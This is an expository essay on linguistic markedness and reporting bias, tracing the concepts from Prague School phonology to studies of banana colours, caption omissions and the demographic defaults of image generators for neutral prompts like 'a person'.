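# How markedness and reporting bias shape the defaults of generative models

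## What do "marked", "default" and "reporting bias" mean?

In linguistics, markedness is an imbalance between the two sides of a contrast. Linguists call the side with an extra specification marked, as in "male nurse", and the side without it unmarked, as in "nurse". People take the unmarked side as the normal case. Linguists first used the idea in the 1930s to describe speech sounds, and it later spread to grammar, word meanings and the ways people talk about social groups. Researchers now also apply it to generative models, computer systems that learn from very large collections of text and pictures and then produce new text or pictures. Those collections are a lopsided record of the world because people tend to mention what is unusual and leave the usual unsaid.

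Bananas are the stock example of reporting bias. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) counted word pairs in Google's corpus of books and found that "green banana" was more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana" (332% more). Most people would agree that bananas are typically yellow, so writers seldom need to mention the colour. Image captions show the same skew. In *Is BERT Blind?*, Alper and colleagues (2023) searched 2.33 billion English captions from LAION, a public collection of web images and their accompanying text. The colour word that most often came directly before "banana" was green, and the one that most often came before "swan" was black.

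Reporting bias is the gap between how often something occurs in the world and how often people mention it. People mention some things more often than they occur and others less. For example, everyone breathes but almost nobody writes about it, so the phrase "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe". *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) takes this example from earlier work on text and examines reporting bias in image captions. Someone might caption a photo "at the game today!" without counting the 37 people standing behind the field, because the number doesn't interest them, even though it is neither typical nor obvious. Reporting bias therefore covers more than the omission of typical things, but typicality, meaning how usual a property is for its kind, matters most for what follows.

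Image generators asked for a person overproduce people whose traits tend to go unmentioned, the opposite of what the banana example might suggest. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave two commercial generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, the phrases "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being", 400 times each. Face-analysis software classified 96.4% of the 3,200 people generated as white. Their average apparent age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT Image. These are roughly the people whose race and age an English-speaking caption writer would see no need to state. The software's labels are only proxies, and Gemini's faces varied more in skin tone than the label "white" suggests, but the concentration is too strong to be noise.

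A neutral prompt is a request that does not state the attribute under study, such as "a person". A model's default is the value it supplies for an attribute the prompt leaves open. The habit of not mentioning what is normal seems to produce too many green bananas in some cases and too many "normal" people in others. Explaining how both can happen requires knowing what the different kinds of model learn from.

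### Three ways of learning from words and pictures

A language model learns about objects such as bananas only from text. The training software hides a word, either the next one in a passage or one in the middle, and the model assigns a probability to every word that might fill the gap. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word the writer used would get a higher probability next time. After enough passages, the model's probabilities come to resemble the habits of writers. "Green" gains probability before "banana" because writers have put it there. The model may favour a different colour after "most bananas are", because writers may complete that phrase differently. Even so, Paik and colleagues found that the colours which several early language models assigned to objects followed the skewed text more closely than they followed people's judgements.

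A contrastive model learns to score how well an image and a text match. The best-known one is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. One of its networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. Training uses batches of captioned images and moves each image's numbers closer to those of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch. The model therefore learns from a caption whatever helps to distinguish its image from the others. Given an image and some candidate captions, CLIP returns a score for each caption, but it does not generate text or images.

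A text-to-image model learns to produce a picture from a caption. In the widespread diffusion method, developers add random noise to a training picture and train a network to remove it, using the caption as a clue. Once trained, the network starts from pure noise and a user's prompt and removes the noise step by step until a picture appears. Other designs assemble the picture piece by piece, much as a language model assembles a sentence. Both kinds of model train on pictures with texts attached, so they can learn details that the texts omit. A photograph captioned "a bunch of bananas" usually shows yellow fruit, even though the caption doesn't mention the colour. The rarity of the phrase "yellow banana" also does little harm because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, models that learn from both images and text can combine the meanings of "yellow" and "banana", each of which is common.

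### What a sentence can leave open and a picture cannot

"Someone is at the door" doesn't mention the visitor's height, age or skin tone, and listeners don't find it incomplete. A photorealistic picture of the visitor has to show all three. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) gives many similar examples. "A monkey cutting a cake" implies a knife or similar tool, and the picture must contain a particular one. A carpet needs a texture, a scene needs a light source, and people will normally wear clothes even if the prompt mentions none. Hutchinson and colleagues call such details unmarked defaults and observe that there is no obvious limit to how many a short description leaves out. They expect a model to fall back on the correlations in its training data when a prompt doesn't specify something.

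Pictures leave things open too, but not the same things that text does. Grape juice and red wine can look identical in a cup, so one image can fit two contradictory sentences. An artist can also make a picture vaguer deliberately. A stick figure has no skin tone, and a figure facing away from the viewer shows no particular face. Balestri ruled out most of these options by adding the word "photorealistic" to every prompt.

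An image generator has defaults because each picture of a person must show one age and one skin tone, even if the prompt specifies neither. But a thousand pictures of "a person" could still vary as much as the people on a city street. The need to show something therefore doesn't explain why the default rate, the share of outputs for a neutral prompt that show a given value, is close to 100% for some values. Markedness is one possible explanation for part of this pattern, and its history shows how much it was meant to explain.

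### From sounds to donkeys

Nikolai Trubetzkoy and Roman Jakobson, two Russian-born linguists of the Prague School, developed the concept of markedness in the 1930s. Trubetzkoy studied pairs of speech sounds in which one member has a feature that the other lacks. He called the member with the feature mark-bearing and the other markless. For example, speakers vibrate their vocal cords for the consonant *d* but not for *t*, so *d* seems to be the mark-bearing member. But he did not think that phonetics alone could settle this, because one could equally describe *t* as having a tenseness that *d* lacks. He therefore looked at positions where the contrast disappears and treated the sound that still occurs there as markless. In German, only *t* occurs at the end of a syllable, so *Rad* ("wheel") and *Rat* ("advice") sound the same, and *t* is the markless member.

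Jakobson applied the idea to meaning. He observed in 1932 that Russian *oslica* specifies a female donkey, whereas *osël*, "donkey", doesn't specify sex and can refer to any donkey. The contrast is between A (female) and indifference to A, rather than between A and not-A. English "bitch" and "dog" work in the same way.

An unmarked word can also take on a narrower meaning. If someone asks in Russian whether an animal is an *oslica* (a female donkey), the answer "No, an *osël*" means that the donkey is male. Jakobson attributed this narrower meaning to the situation and distinguished it from the word's general meaning, but did not say exactly when it arises. It does not always arise. For example, nobody answers "Is that a bus?" with "No, a vehicle". The distinction between general and narrower meanings fits neutral prompts well. "A person" can refer to anyone, but a generator that returns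 almost only young white adults behaves as if the phrase had a narrower meaning.

In 1966 the American linguist Joseph Greenberg counted grammatical forms in Sanskrit, Latin, Russian and French texts. He found that singular nouns were about three times as frequent as plural ones, with comparable imbalances between the present tense and other tenses and between active and passive verbs. The more frequent forms were the ones Jakobson's approach would call unmarked. Many linguists then began to use "unmarked" for whatever was frequent, natural or expected, which made the term less precise.

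### Four things "marked" can mean

*Against markedness (and what to replace it with)* (Haspelmath, 2006) distinguishes twelve senses of "markedness" in the linguistic literature. Four of them matter for generative models.

Semantic specification is Jakobson's sense, in which the marked word has the narrower meaning. In overt coding, the marked expression has extra form. "Lioness" has an ending that "lion" lacks, and "female doctor" has a word that "doctor" lacks. A noun without a modifier for the attribute in question, such as "doctor" here, is a bare label. Extra form and extra meaning usually go together, but "bitch" is narrower than "dog" without being built from it. A word can also be called marked because it is rare in texts or because the thing it names is rare in the world.

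These senses of "marked" can conflict sharply, as "yellow banana" shows. It is as marked as "green banana" in meaning and form, since both phrases narrow "banana" and add one word to it. But "yellow banana" is the rarer phrase in texts, even though yellow bananas are more common than green ones in the shops and kitchens where most English speakers see them. Someone who calls yellow bananas unmarked and someone who calls them marked may therefore both be right, because they are using the word in different senses.

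Showing such a gap requires a measure of the world that does not come from text. Paik and colleagues criticised an earlier study for taking objects' true colours from word pairs in Wikipedia, which has the same bias. They instead paid online workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours. In Google's books, a colour word came before the object's name in an average of 5.6% of mentions for objects with a single typical colour, such as carrots, 9.7% for objects with a few typical colours, such as apples, and 20.3% for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts and cars. The percentages in Wikipedia were lower but followed the same order. The ratings record what people believe about objects, not counts of their actual colours, but they do not depend on what anyone chose to write down.

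Haspelmath gives plainer examples of the same mismatch. "Beetle" is a much rarer word than "dog", although the world has many more beetles. People talk about eating far more than about going to the bathroom, though they don't eat correspondingly more often. How often something appears in text depends on how relevant speakers find it, as well as on how common it is.

A phrase can be rare because its subject is common, which a count of phrases doesn't show. Much of what people write about bananas without a colour word is presumably about yellow ones. Yellow bananas are then a frequent topic, so "banana" alone is enough to refer to them and people rarely write "yellow banana". Haspelmath describes the same process with eggs. English speakers talk mostly about hens' eggs, so they can just say "egg" for those, but they need the extra word in "ostrich egg".

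### Whether the term is worth keeping

Haspelmath wanted linguists to stop using the term "markedness", partly because authors switched between its senses without noticing. His more serious objection was that the term isn't needed to explain why some expressions are shorter than others. Speakers save effort, so frequent expressions become or stay short, while rarer ones keep their length or gain a modifier. Speakers may have shortened "chicken egg" to "egg" once hens were everywhere, or they may have formed "ostrich egg" from a word that had only ever meant hens' eggs. Either way, if frequent use produces the short form, calling that form "unmarked" doesn't help explain it. He wanted authors to write "frequent", "uncoded" or "more specific" instead, depending on which they mean.

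Haspelmath rejected the objection that he has cause and effect backwards. According to this objection, unmarked words may be frequent because they are also used where the contrast doesn't matter, as in "How deep is it?", which does not presuppose that anything is deep. He replied that "deep" occurs 97 times per million words of English and "shallow" 15 times, and that singulars make up 70–85% of nouns in Greenberg's samples. For contexts where the contrast doesn't matter to produce the imbalance between singular and plural, they would have to make up roughly 40–70% of all contexts, which he thought wholly implausible.

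Bybee (2010), in *Markedness*, concedes much of this. She thinks a word that has come to mean little more than "unusual" is of no use to science, but that the phenomena behind it are real and need explaining. The same member of a pair does tend to have no ending, have irregular forms, be learned early by children and be used often. Frequency explains much of this pattern, but she doubts that it explains all of it. She also asks how bare forms get their meaning. In a language without number endings, a bare noun can refer to one thing or several. Once speakers always add an ending for the plural, hearers begin to infer "one" from its absence.

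This gives a defender of the term an argument, because "unmarked" relates an expression to an alternative that the speaker could have chosen but didn't, whereas "frequent" describes the expression alone. The inference from what is missing depends on that relation. Haspelmath accepts the inference but classes it as pragmatics, the study of how hearers get from what a speaker says to what the speaker means, so the two sides disagree partly about labels. For generative models, it seems best to use "marked" only for the presence of an extra specification, and "rare in text" or "rare in the world" for counts. Naming the counts separately clears up much of the confusion over bananas.

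### Who counts as unmarked

In a 1930 letter to Trubetzkoy, Jakobson was already treating markedness as a pattern in culture at large. By 1982 the linguist Linda Waugh was applying it to pairs such as male and female, white and black, and sighted and blind. Scholars of race in the 1990s described whiteness as an unmarked norm that makes other identities stand out by comparison. In much English-language text, a writer who mentions "a Black lawyer" or "a woman engineer" will call a white man in the same job just "a lawyer" or "an engineer". Balestri reviews experiments that show a similar pattern in how people interpret gendered language. Masculine forms with a supposedly general meaning lead listeners to think of men, even when they are explicitly told to take the forms generally.

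Scholars disagree about whether frequency or social power puts a group in this position. A group's share of the world's population does not explain it. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, compared pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion and found that those for "person" corresponded most closely to light-skinned Western men, who make up less than a quarter of humanity. Population share also could not explain a male norm, since about half of all people are women.

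How often people talk about something is a better explanation for which term is unmarked. In Maidu, a Native Californian language, *majdy* means "human being". Among the Maidu, hearers ordinarily take it to refer to a Maidu person, and speakers call a white person *wolem majdy*. Most of the people the Maidu talked about were Maidu, so the bare word was enough for them, and outsiders needed a modifier. Power doesn't explain this pattern, because the Maidu did not dominate white Californians. The example, which Haspelmath takes from Greenberg, suggests that which term is unmarked can depend entirely on the community using it.

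One reply to the argument from power is that power may itself be a cause of frequency. Haspelmath attributes the higher frequency of "poet" over "poetess" to a culture in which more men than women got recognition for their poetry, and recognition is a form of social standing. Power also affects whose conversations become the books, news pages and captions that a model learns from. On this view, power affects who gets written about, and the resulting frequencies affect how they are written about. This reading seems more plausible to me, although word counts can't confirm it because they would look the same whatever caused them.

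[Correction: the last sentence above contains a slip. It should read: "That seems the more plausible reading, although a count of words cannot confirm it, because the count looks the same whatever produced it."]

The two accounts predict different things when a group is common in talk about a subject but has less power in society, as with women in nursing. English speakers say "male nurse" but call a woman just a "nurse". In the priesthood, which was traditionally male, they say "priest" for a man and "priestess" for a woman. Frequency within the occupation predicts both patterns, while a rule that the powerful group is always unmarked fails for nursing. A defender of the power account can still say that power steered women into nursing.

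The unmarked value depends on the category, and this is true of sounds too. A chapter in *Current Approaches to Phonological Theory* describes voicing as marked in obstruents, the consonants such as *t* and *d* that obstruct the flow of air, and as unmarked in vowels. The unmarked value can also change over time. In several Mayan languages of Chiapas, the word *čih* meant "deer", and when Europeans brought sheep, speakers called them "cotton deer". As sheep became more important, speakers dropped the modifier. In Tenejapa Tzeltal, *čih* now means "sheep", and speakers add a word meaning "wild" to refer to deer.

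When Balestri prompted two image generators with "a person", Gemini drew women in 99% of its pictures and GPT Image drew men in 63.7%. Both received the same English phrase, so its unmarked reading cannot by itself explain the opposite results. The choice of training pictures and the developers' later tuning are other possible causes, but a study of outputs alone cannot separate them. Small changes in wording also affected the results. GPT Image drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" and women 72.5% of the time for "someone".

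## Why do people leave the typical unsaid?

Speakers rarely say "yellow banana", though adding "yellow" takes almost no effort. The usual explanation comes from Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, who proposed in 1975 that listeners expect speakers to cooperate, and who set out cooperation as a set of maxims. *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) quotes the two halves of his maxim of quantity as "Make your contribution as informative as is required" and "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required".

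The first half rules out "the banana" when a green one and a yellow one are side by side and the listener can't tell which is meant. The second half rules out "the yellow banana" when the listener would have assumed yellow anyway. What a speaker may omit therefore depends on what the listener already knows. Adults can leave out a lot when they talk about bananas because they share so much knowledge of them.

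### A trillion words of web text

Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) used the maxim to explain a problem in computer science. Programs that collected common-sense knowledge from text tended to rate things as more likely to be true the more often people wrote them. Gordon and Van Durme checked this assumption against Google's counts of short word sequences in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.84 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times, the comparison used in the previous section. "Was late" was 15 times as frequent as "was on time". "Won the race" occurred 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

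Mentions of crashes can be compared with real crash rates. In the United States in 2006, there was one motorcycle crash per 122,000 miles travelled, one car crash per 388,000 miles and one plane crash per 80 million miles. The web text mentioned car crashes 1.75 million times, plane crashes 604,000 times and motorcycle crashes 269,000 times. That is about 7,300 mentions for each plane crash, 2.7 for each motorcycle crash and 0.4 for each car crash. The web pages also covered other years and countries, so these ratios can only be compared with each other, but the differences are enormous.

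Rarity only partly explains what people mention. After "his", "her", "my" or "your", the word "eye" or "eyes" occurred 18.5 million times and "spleen" 47,000 times. Nearly everyone has both, and readers expect this, so rarity doesn't explain the difference. People presumably write more about eyes because eyes matter more in the situations they describe.

The method of counting also affects the results. Gordon and Van Durme also used Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims such as "a person may have eyes". Knext produced that claim almost a million times and the matching claim about spleens fewer than 1,600 times. But it produced more claims about breathing (41,215) than about murder (16,890), partly because it discarded claims about murder that lacked a victim.

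Gordon and Van Durme offered five hypotheses about reporting bias, which they illustrated with examples rather than tested:

1. The more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the main point of an utterance. They mention "a man with one leg" but not "the man with two legs", and they don't add that a suicide bomber died.
2. People report what they value even when it is unsurprising. News of a forest fire includes the homes destroyed and the people killed, but seldom the chipmunks. Brown hair is common, yet people mention it more often than red hair (595,000 times against 383,000), although red hair still gets far more than its share.
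3. People leave out trivial facts even when they are unusual. A scratch on the left bicep may be rarer than a pregnancy, but few people would report it.
4. The bias varies by genre. Sports pages over-report matches, and celebrity magazines over-report scandals.
5. Some basic knowledge hardly ever appears in text, because people are born with it or learn it before they learn to speak. An example is that an object can't be in two places at once.

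Only the first of these follows directly from the maxim of quantity. The second and third concern what people find interesting, which Gordon and Van Durme regard as more a psychological or social matter than a linguistic one. Murders and plane crashes are both unusual and gripping, so we can't tell from their counts which property matters more. The colour of a banana makes the two easier to separate, because few people find it interesting in itself.

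### The maxim as a calculation

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework turns Grice's reasoning into probabilities. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published the basic model in 2012, and *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains it step by step. The model starts with an imaginary literal listener, who knows what words mean but doesn't think about why the speaker chose them. A speaker picks an utterance by predicting how this listener will react. In the formulas below, *s* is the state of the world (here, the banana's colour) and *u* is the utterance.

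Literal listener: L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × T(u, s)

Utility for the speaker: U(u, s) = log L(s | u) − C(u)

Speaker: S(u | s) ∝ exp(α × U(u, s))

P(s) is the prior, the probability the listener gives to each colour before hearing anything. T(u, s) is 1 if the utterance is true of that colour and 0 if false. The ∝ means the values are rescaled to add up to 1. L(s | u) is the probability the listener gives to the colour after hearing the utterance. Its logarithm is 0 if the listener becomes certain of the true colour, and more negative the less likely the listener finds that colour. C(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as the effort of saying an extra word. The rationality α determines how consistently the speaker picks the utterance with the highest utility. At 0 the speaker chooses at random, and at very high values the speaker almost always picks that utterance.

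Suppose that 90% of bananas are yellow and 10% are green, and that the listener knows this. Let α be 1, and let the speaker either say just "banana" with no penalty or add the true colour with a penalty of 1. If the banana is yellow, "banana" leaves the listener 90% sure of the right colour, so it scores 0.9. "Yellow banana" makes the listener certain, but the penalty reduces its score from 1 to exp(−1), or about 0.37. The speaker therefore mentions the colour with probability 0.37 / (0.9 + 0.37), or about 29%. If the banana is green, "banana" scores only 0.1 and "green banana" again scores 0.37, so the speaker mentions the colour about 79% of the time.

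These percentages are mention rates. A mention rate is the probability that a speaker states an attribute, given that it is present. Out of 1,000 bananas, the speaker would call about 261 of the 900 yellow ones "yellow" and about 79 of the 100 green ones "green". Green therefore makes up about 23% of the mentioned colours but only 10% of the bananas. A higher cost makes the speaker mention both colours less often, but the rate for yellow falls faster:

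| Cost of adding the colour | Mention rate, yellow | Mention rate, green | Green share of mentioned colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 91% | 16% |
| 1 | 29% | 79% | 23% |
| 2 | 13% | 58% | 33% |
| 3 | 5% | 33% | 41% |

With α at 1, green's share approaches but never exceeds 50% as the cost rises. In the book counts by Paik and colleagues, "green banana" makes up about 81% of all uses of "green banana" and "yellow banana". A more rational speaker can come close to this. If α and the cost are both 2, the mention rates are 2% for yellow and 65% for green, and green's share is 76%. This doesn't confirm the model, because the 90% is an assumption and two adjustable numbers can fit many results. Writers also choose their topics, and a cookbook may mention green bananas because a recipe uses them.

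In this model, the skew comes entirely from the listener's knowledge that bananas are usually yellow. Scontras and colleagues usually give the literal listener a flat prior, under which all states are equally likely, so the listener would find green as likely as yellow after hearing "banana". At a cost of 1, the speaker would then mention a banana's colour 42% of the time, whether it was green or yellow, and green would make up 10% of mentions, the same as its share of bananas.

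### Do speakers behave this way?

Experiments can vary how typical an object's colour is while keeping the situation the same. In *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions* (Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes, 2015), Dutch-speaking students saw six objects on a screen and described a marked one so that someone else could find it. The marked object was always the only one of its kind, so a description like "the tomato" was enough. Other participants had rated how characteristic each colour was of its object, from 0 to 100. Speakers named the colour more often when its rating was lower (correlation −0.86).

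In a second experiment, speakers named an object's colour in 75.3% of descriptions when the colour was atypical and 14.3% when it was typical. None of the 31 speakers named typical colours more often than atypical ones. The effect was somewhat weaker for objects with a distinctive shape, such as a lobster, which people can recognise without colour. Westerbeek and colleagues also used software to check whether the atypical colours were brighter or higher in contrast, and found no such difference.

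These results fit the maxim, but Westerbeek and colleagues explain them differently. They think that a blue pepper catches the speaker's attention because it clashes with what the speaker knows about peppers, and that speakers tend to name what catches their attention. On this view, speakers could omit typical colours without considering what the listener needs.

Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?*, tested whether speakers also consider the listener. Spanish speakers asked an experimenter to click on one of twelve objects, all of different kinds. Some participants first read a warning that earlier speakers had caused confusion by overlooking a second object of the same kind. The warning didn't mention colour, but it raised the rate at which participants mentioned atypical colours, such as a pink banana's, from 14% to 67%. For objects that come in many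 colours, the rate rose from 6% to 16%, which was not statistically significant. Participants never mentioned typical colours, with or without the warning.

The participants seem to have realised that someone who hears "banana" will look for something yellow. If the warning had only made them pay more attention to colour, it should have had a similar effect on all the objects. But there were only 29 participants, and speakers must notice an odd colour before they can decide to help the listener, so both attention and helpfulness may play a part.

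Speakers sometimes omit a typical colour even when the listener needs it. Degen and colleagues had 61 pairs of people play a similar game online with seven fruits and vegetables in typical, less typical and very atypical colours. Some speakers called a yellow banana just "banana" even though a banana of another colour was also on the screen. They presumably trusted the listener to pick the most typical one. Speakers always mentioned the colour of a blue banana when another banana was present.

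Evidence from outside the laboratory is less direct. In *Remarkable Features*, Bergey (2023) collected adjective-noun pairs from recordings of American families at home and of British adults talking to each other. Online raters judged 4,779 pairs on questions such as "How common is it for a cow to be a brown cow?", using a seven-point scale from "never" to "always". The average rating was almost one point below "about half the time", both for parents talking to children and for adults talking to each other. Parents described typical features somewhat more often to younger children, as the maxim would predict if parents considered how little the children knew.

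Bergey's result shows that everyday speech contains few direct statements of what things are usually like, but a low average doesn't by itself show that people avoid typical features. Shirts come in so many colours that no single colour applies to half of them, so a speaker who named shirt colours at random would also get a low score. To measure omission, one would need to know, as the experimenters did, which objects the speakers were looking at.

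### Speakers often say more than they need to

People often don't follow the second half of the maxim. If a display contains only one small pin, many speakers will still call it "the small blue pin". They add unnecessary colour words much more readily than unnecessary size words, and they do so more often when the objects in view vary more.

Rubio-Fernández found particularly high rates for clothes. Participants asked for one of four paper garments, all of different types, so "the dress" would have been enough. The table shows how often they added the colour anyway:

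| Garments on the screen | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Four different colours | 95% | 59% |
| All the same colour | 37% | 5% |

Rubio-Fernández argues that an unnecessary colour word can be efficient because it speeds up the listener's search. In English the colour comes before the noun, so a listener who hears "the blue" can start looking for something blue. In Spanish it usually comes after the noun, when the listener may already have found the object. In a parallel study with geometrical figures in different colours, English speakers included an unnecessary colour word 46% of the time and Spanish speakers 14%. Faster search doesn't explain why over a third of the English descriptions of garments included the colour when all the garments shared it. Rubio-Fernández suggests that colour is so central to clothing that people mention it by habit.

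Degen and colleagues keep the RSA framework but let a description fit an object more or less well, rather than being simply true or false of it. "Small" is a less reliable guide than "blue" because what counts as small depends on the comparison, so adding "blue" to "the small pin" makes the listener more likely to pick the right one. Nouns also vary in fit. When raters scored how well "banana" fits different bananas on a scale from 0 to 1, a yellow one got 0.98, a brown one 0.66 and a blue one 0.42. Since "banana" already fits a yellow banana almost perfectly, adding "yellow" gains nothing, whereas adding "blue" to describe a blue one gains a lot.

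The version of this model that best matched speakers' choices in the fruit and vegetable game had no penalty for longer or rarer phrases. This fits poorly with the simple calculation above, in which a speaker with no such penalty would mention yellow at least half the time. People may leave out "yellow" more because it helps the listener so little than to save effort. However, when the colour was unnecessary and no other object shared it, the model without the penalty predicted phrases such as "yellow banana" somewhat more often than people used them.

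Reporting bias requires only that speakers mention typical properties less often than atypical ones. This condition is weaker than Grice's maxim that they be as brief as possible, and the experiments strongly support the weaker condition. How often speakers mention a colour depends on the kind of object, the language and what else is in view, so collections of English and Spanish text may well be skewed to different degrees. It may also depend on whether the listener can see the object. Rubio-Fernández cites earlier work in which storytellers specified atypical objects more often when their listeners had no picture to look at. Books and image captions could therefore differ in what they omit.

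### What listeners infer from plain and unusual phrases

RSA's third step is a pragmatic listener, who interprets an utterance by considering how likely the speaker would have been to choose it in each possible state. In the calculation with a cost of 1, the speaker says just "banana" for about 639 of the 900 yellow bananas and 21 of the 100 green ones. After hearing "banana", the pragmatic listener should be 97% sure that the banana is yellow, up from 90%, because the missing colour word is evidence that it isn't green. Jakobson noticed this kind of narrowing in the Russian word for "donkey".

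In 1984, the linguist Laurence Horn described a general division of labour in which speakers use plain phrases for typical situations and unusual phrases for atypical ones. Stephen Levinson later called the inference listeners draw from plain phrases I-implicature and the one they draw from unusual phrases M-implicature. "Black Bart killed the sheriff" suggests an ordinary, direct killing, perhaps with a gun. "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests something less direct, although it could literally describe the same event. The listener infers that the speaker avoided "killed" because it didn't quite fit.

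People draw similar conclusions about things they have never seen. Bergey showed adults invented objects with invented names and had a speaker ask for "the toma" or "the blue toma". Participants who heard the colour judged blue to be less common among tomas, even when the speaker needed the word to tell two tomas apart. Children aged five and six who understood the rating scale tended to make the same judgement, but Bergey regards that result as preliminary.

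Suppose a listener looking at a blue toma doesn't know whether 10% or 90% of tomas are blue. With the cost and rationality values from the banana example, a speaker would mention the colour 79% of the time in the first case and 29% in the second. Hearing "blue" therefore multiplies the listener's odds that blue is rare by about 2.7.

Stating something too obvious can suggest that something is unusual. If someone says that Lisa went swimming and brought her swimsuit, a listener may infer that Lisa usually forgets it. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, found that listeners can respond to redundant statements by inferring something that would give the speaker a reason to make them. The evidence is somewhat indirect because, as Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg (2023) point out in *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering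 informationally redundant utterances?*, participants in such experiments rate how typical the event is for the person, and researchers then assume the reasoning behind the rating.

*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) presents a program that carries out these inferences step by step. The program receives a sentence and two possible meanings, one typical and one atypical. It uses a language model to generate other ways to express each meaning and to check whether any of them is simpler than the original sentence. It rules out any meaning that has a simpler expression, then chooses the likelier of those that remain. For "caused the sheriff to die", the simpler "killed" should rule out an ordinary killing and leave the indirect one.

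On 15 short stories, the program chose the expected meaning about 80% of the time for both plain and unusual phrases. When Tsvilodub and colleagues asked the same language model directly which meaning the speaker intended, it almost always chose the typical one, so it was nearly perfect on plain phrases and almost always wrong on unusual ones. The test was small, and the program's judgements of simplicity depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, which the researchers had adjusted during development. The language models named in the paper date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may not need the extra steps.

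## How much do image captions leave out?

With image captions, unlike most other text, researchers can look at what the writer was looking at and check what is missing. Some of them take photographs in which people have labelled everything visible, and compare the labels with the captions. This gives the mention rate directly. Others search a large collection of captions for particular words and count the hits. Counting is cheap enough for billions of captions, but it doesn't show how often the thing was there to be mentioned:

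share of captions that mention X = share of images that show X × mention rate of X

If 1% of captions contain the word "bicycle", bicycles may appear in 1% of the images and always be mentioned, or appear in 10% of the images and be mentioned a tenth of the time.

Each method has its own errors. Comparing captions with labels can't reveal that a caption omits an object nobody labelled, and someone has to decide whether "bird" in a caption counts as mentioning an object labelled "eagle". Word counts can be too high because phrases like "right of way" contain "right of" without describing a position, or too low because a search for "under" misses "beneath".

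Most of the measurements come from three collections. Microsoft's COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes, each with five captions written by paid online workers. Flickr30K has 31,783 photographs of people in everyday activities, also with five captions each. LAION's captions are alt text, the descriptions that websites attach to their images, so the people who wrote them had no instructions from researchers.

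### Objects

A caption names about a third of the objects in a photograph. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (Ferraro, Mostafazadeh and colleagues, 2015) estimated this from 500 photographs in the Flickr8K dataset, to which workers had attached 100,000 labels. The average photograph had 8.04 top-level objects, excluding finer details that were also labelled, and the average caption mentioned 2.7 of them. Several workers had named each object, so both "bird" and "eagle" could count as a match, but Ferraro and colleagues used no other list of synonyms and call the estimate rough.

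COCO captions seem to leave out less. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) compared captions and labels for 73 kinds of object. Even the most under-reported kind was mentioned about half as often as it appeared. This is consistent with the earlier estimate, because Misra and colleagues pooled the five captions of each image, which gave each object five chances to be mentioned. They also looked only at kinds of object with a common name in the captions, whereas the Flickr8K workers labelled whatever they could see.

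For many of the 73 kinds of object, most of the ones that captions missed were small or medium-sized. This suggests that size affects what captions mention, but doesn't prove it. If most of the books in COCO photographs are small, most of the unmentioned books will be small too, even if caption writers pay no attention to size. A firmer test would compare how often captions mention large books and small ones.

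Size is only one influence on what captions mention. *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images* (Berg et al., 2012) groups the influences into composition (such as an object's size and location), meaning (the kind of object or scene) and context (how likely an object is in its scene, or a property in its object). What the people in the picture are doing also matters. *Subjects and Their Objects* (2016) reports that COCO's captions mention 80% of the objects that a person in the image is interacting with. A phone in someone's hand may be tiny, but it is hard to describe what the person is doing without mentioning it.

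Most of these omissions have little to do with typicality. A bicycle in the background goes unmentioned because it doesn't matter to the picture, and an unusual one would matter just as little if nobody could make it out. Typicality has more effect on which properties writers mention when they do mention an object. Misra and colleagues compare captions for two photographs, one of a yellow Vespa scooter and one of yellow bananas. The writers called the Vespa yellow but not the bananas.

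### People

While browsing Flickr30K, Emiel van Miltenburg noticed that writers seemed to mention a baby's race only if the baby was Black or Asian. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (2016), van Miltenburg checked this by searching for phrases such as "Asian baby" and "white baby". The search found three images of Asian babies, four of Black babies and five of white babies. On average, 60% of the descriptions mentioned race for the Asian babies, 40% for the Black babies and 20% for the white babies.

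These percentages are far too high, because the search finds an image only if at least one of its five writers mentioned race. No group's percentage can fall below 20%, however rarely writers mention its race. Van Miltenburg therefore hand-sorted all 697 images with "baby" in a description, and found 504 white, 66 Asian and 36 Black babies. At least one writer mentioned race for about 1% of the white babies, 5% of the Asian babies and 11% of the Black babies. This reverses the order of the Asian and Black babies, though three and four images are too few to rank them. The difference between white babies and the other two groups is better supported, with race mentioned for 5 of the 504 white babies and 7 of the 102 Asian and Black babies.

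Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) made a larger comparison using COCO in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*. They had workers rate the skin colour of 28,315 people in one part of the dataset, then searched the captions in another part for racial terms, checking ambiguous words such as "white" and "black" by hand. If both parts picture the same mix of people, caption writers used a racial term for 0.03% of the people who appeared white and 0.54% of those who appeared Black. In 26.9% of the cases where they used one for a white person, the same caption also mentioned someone of another race, as in "the white woman and Black woman".

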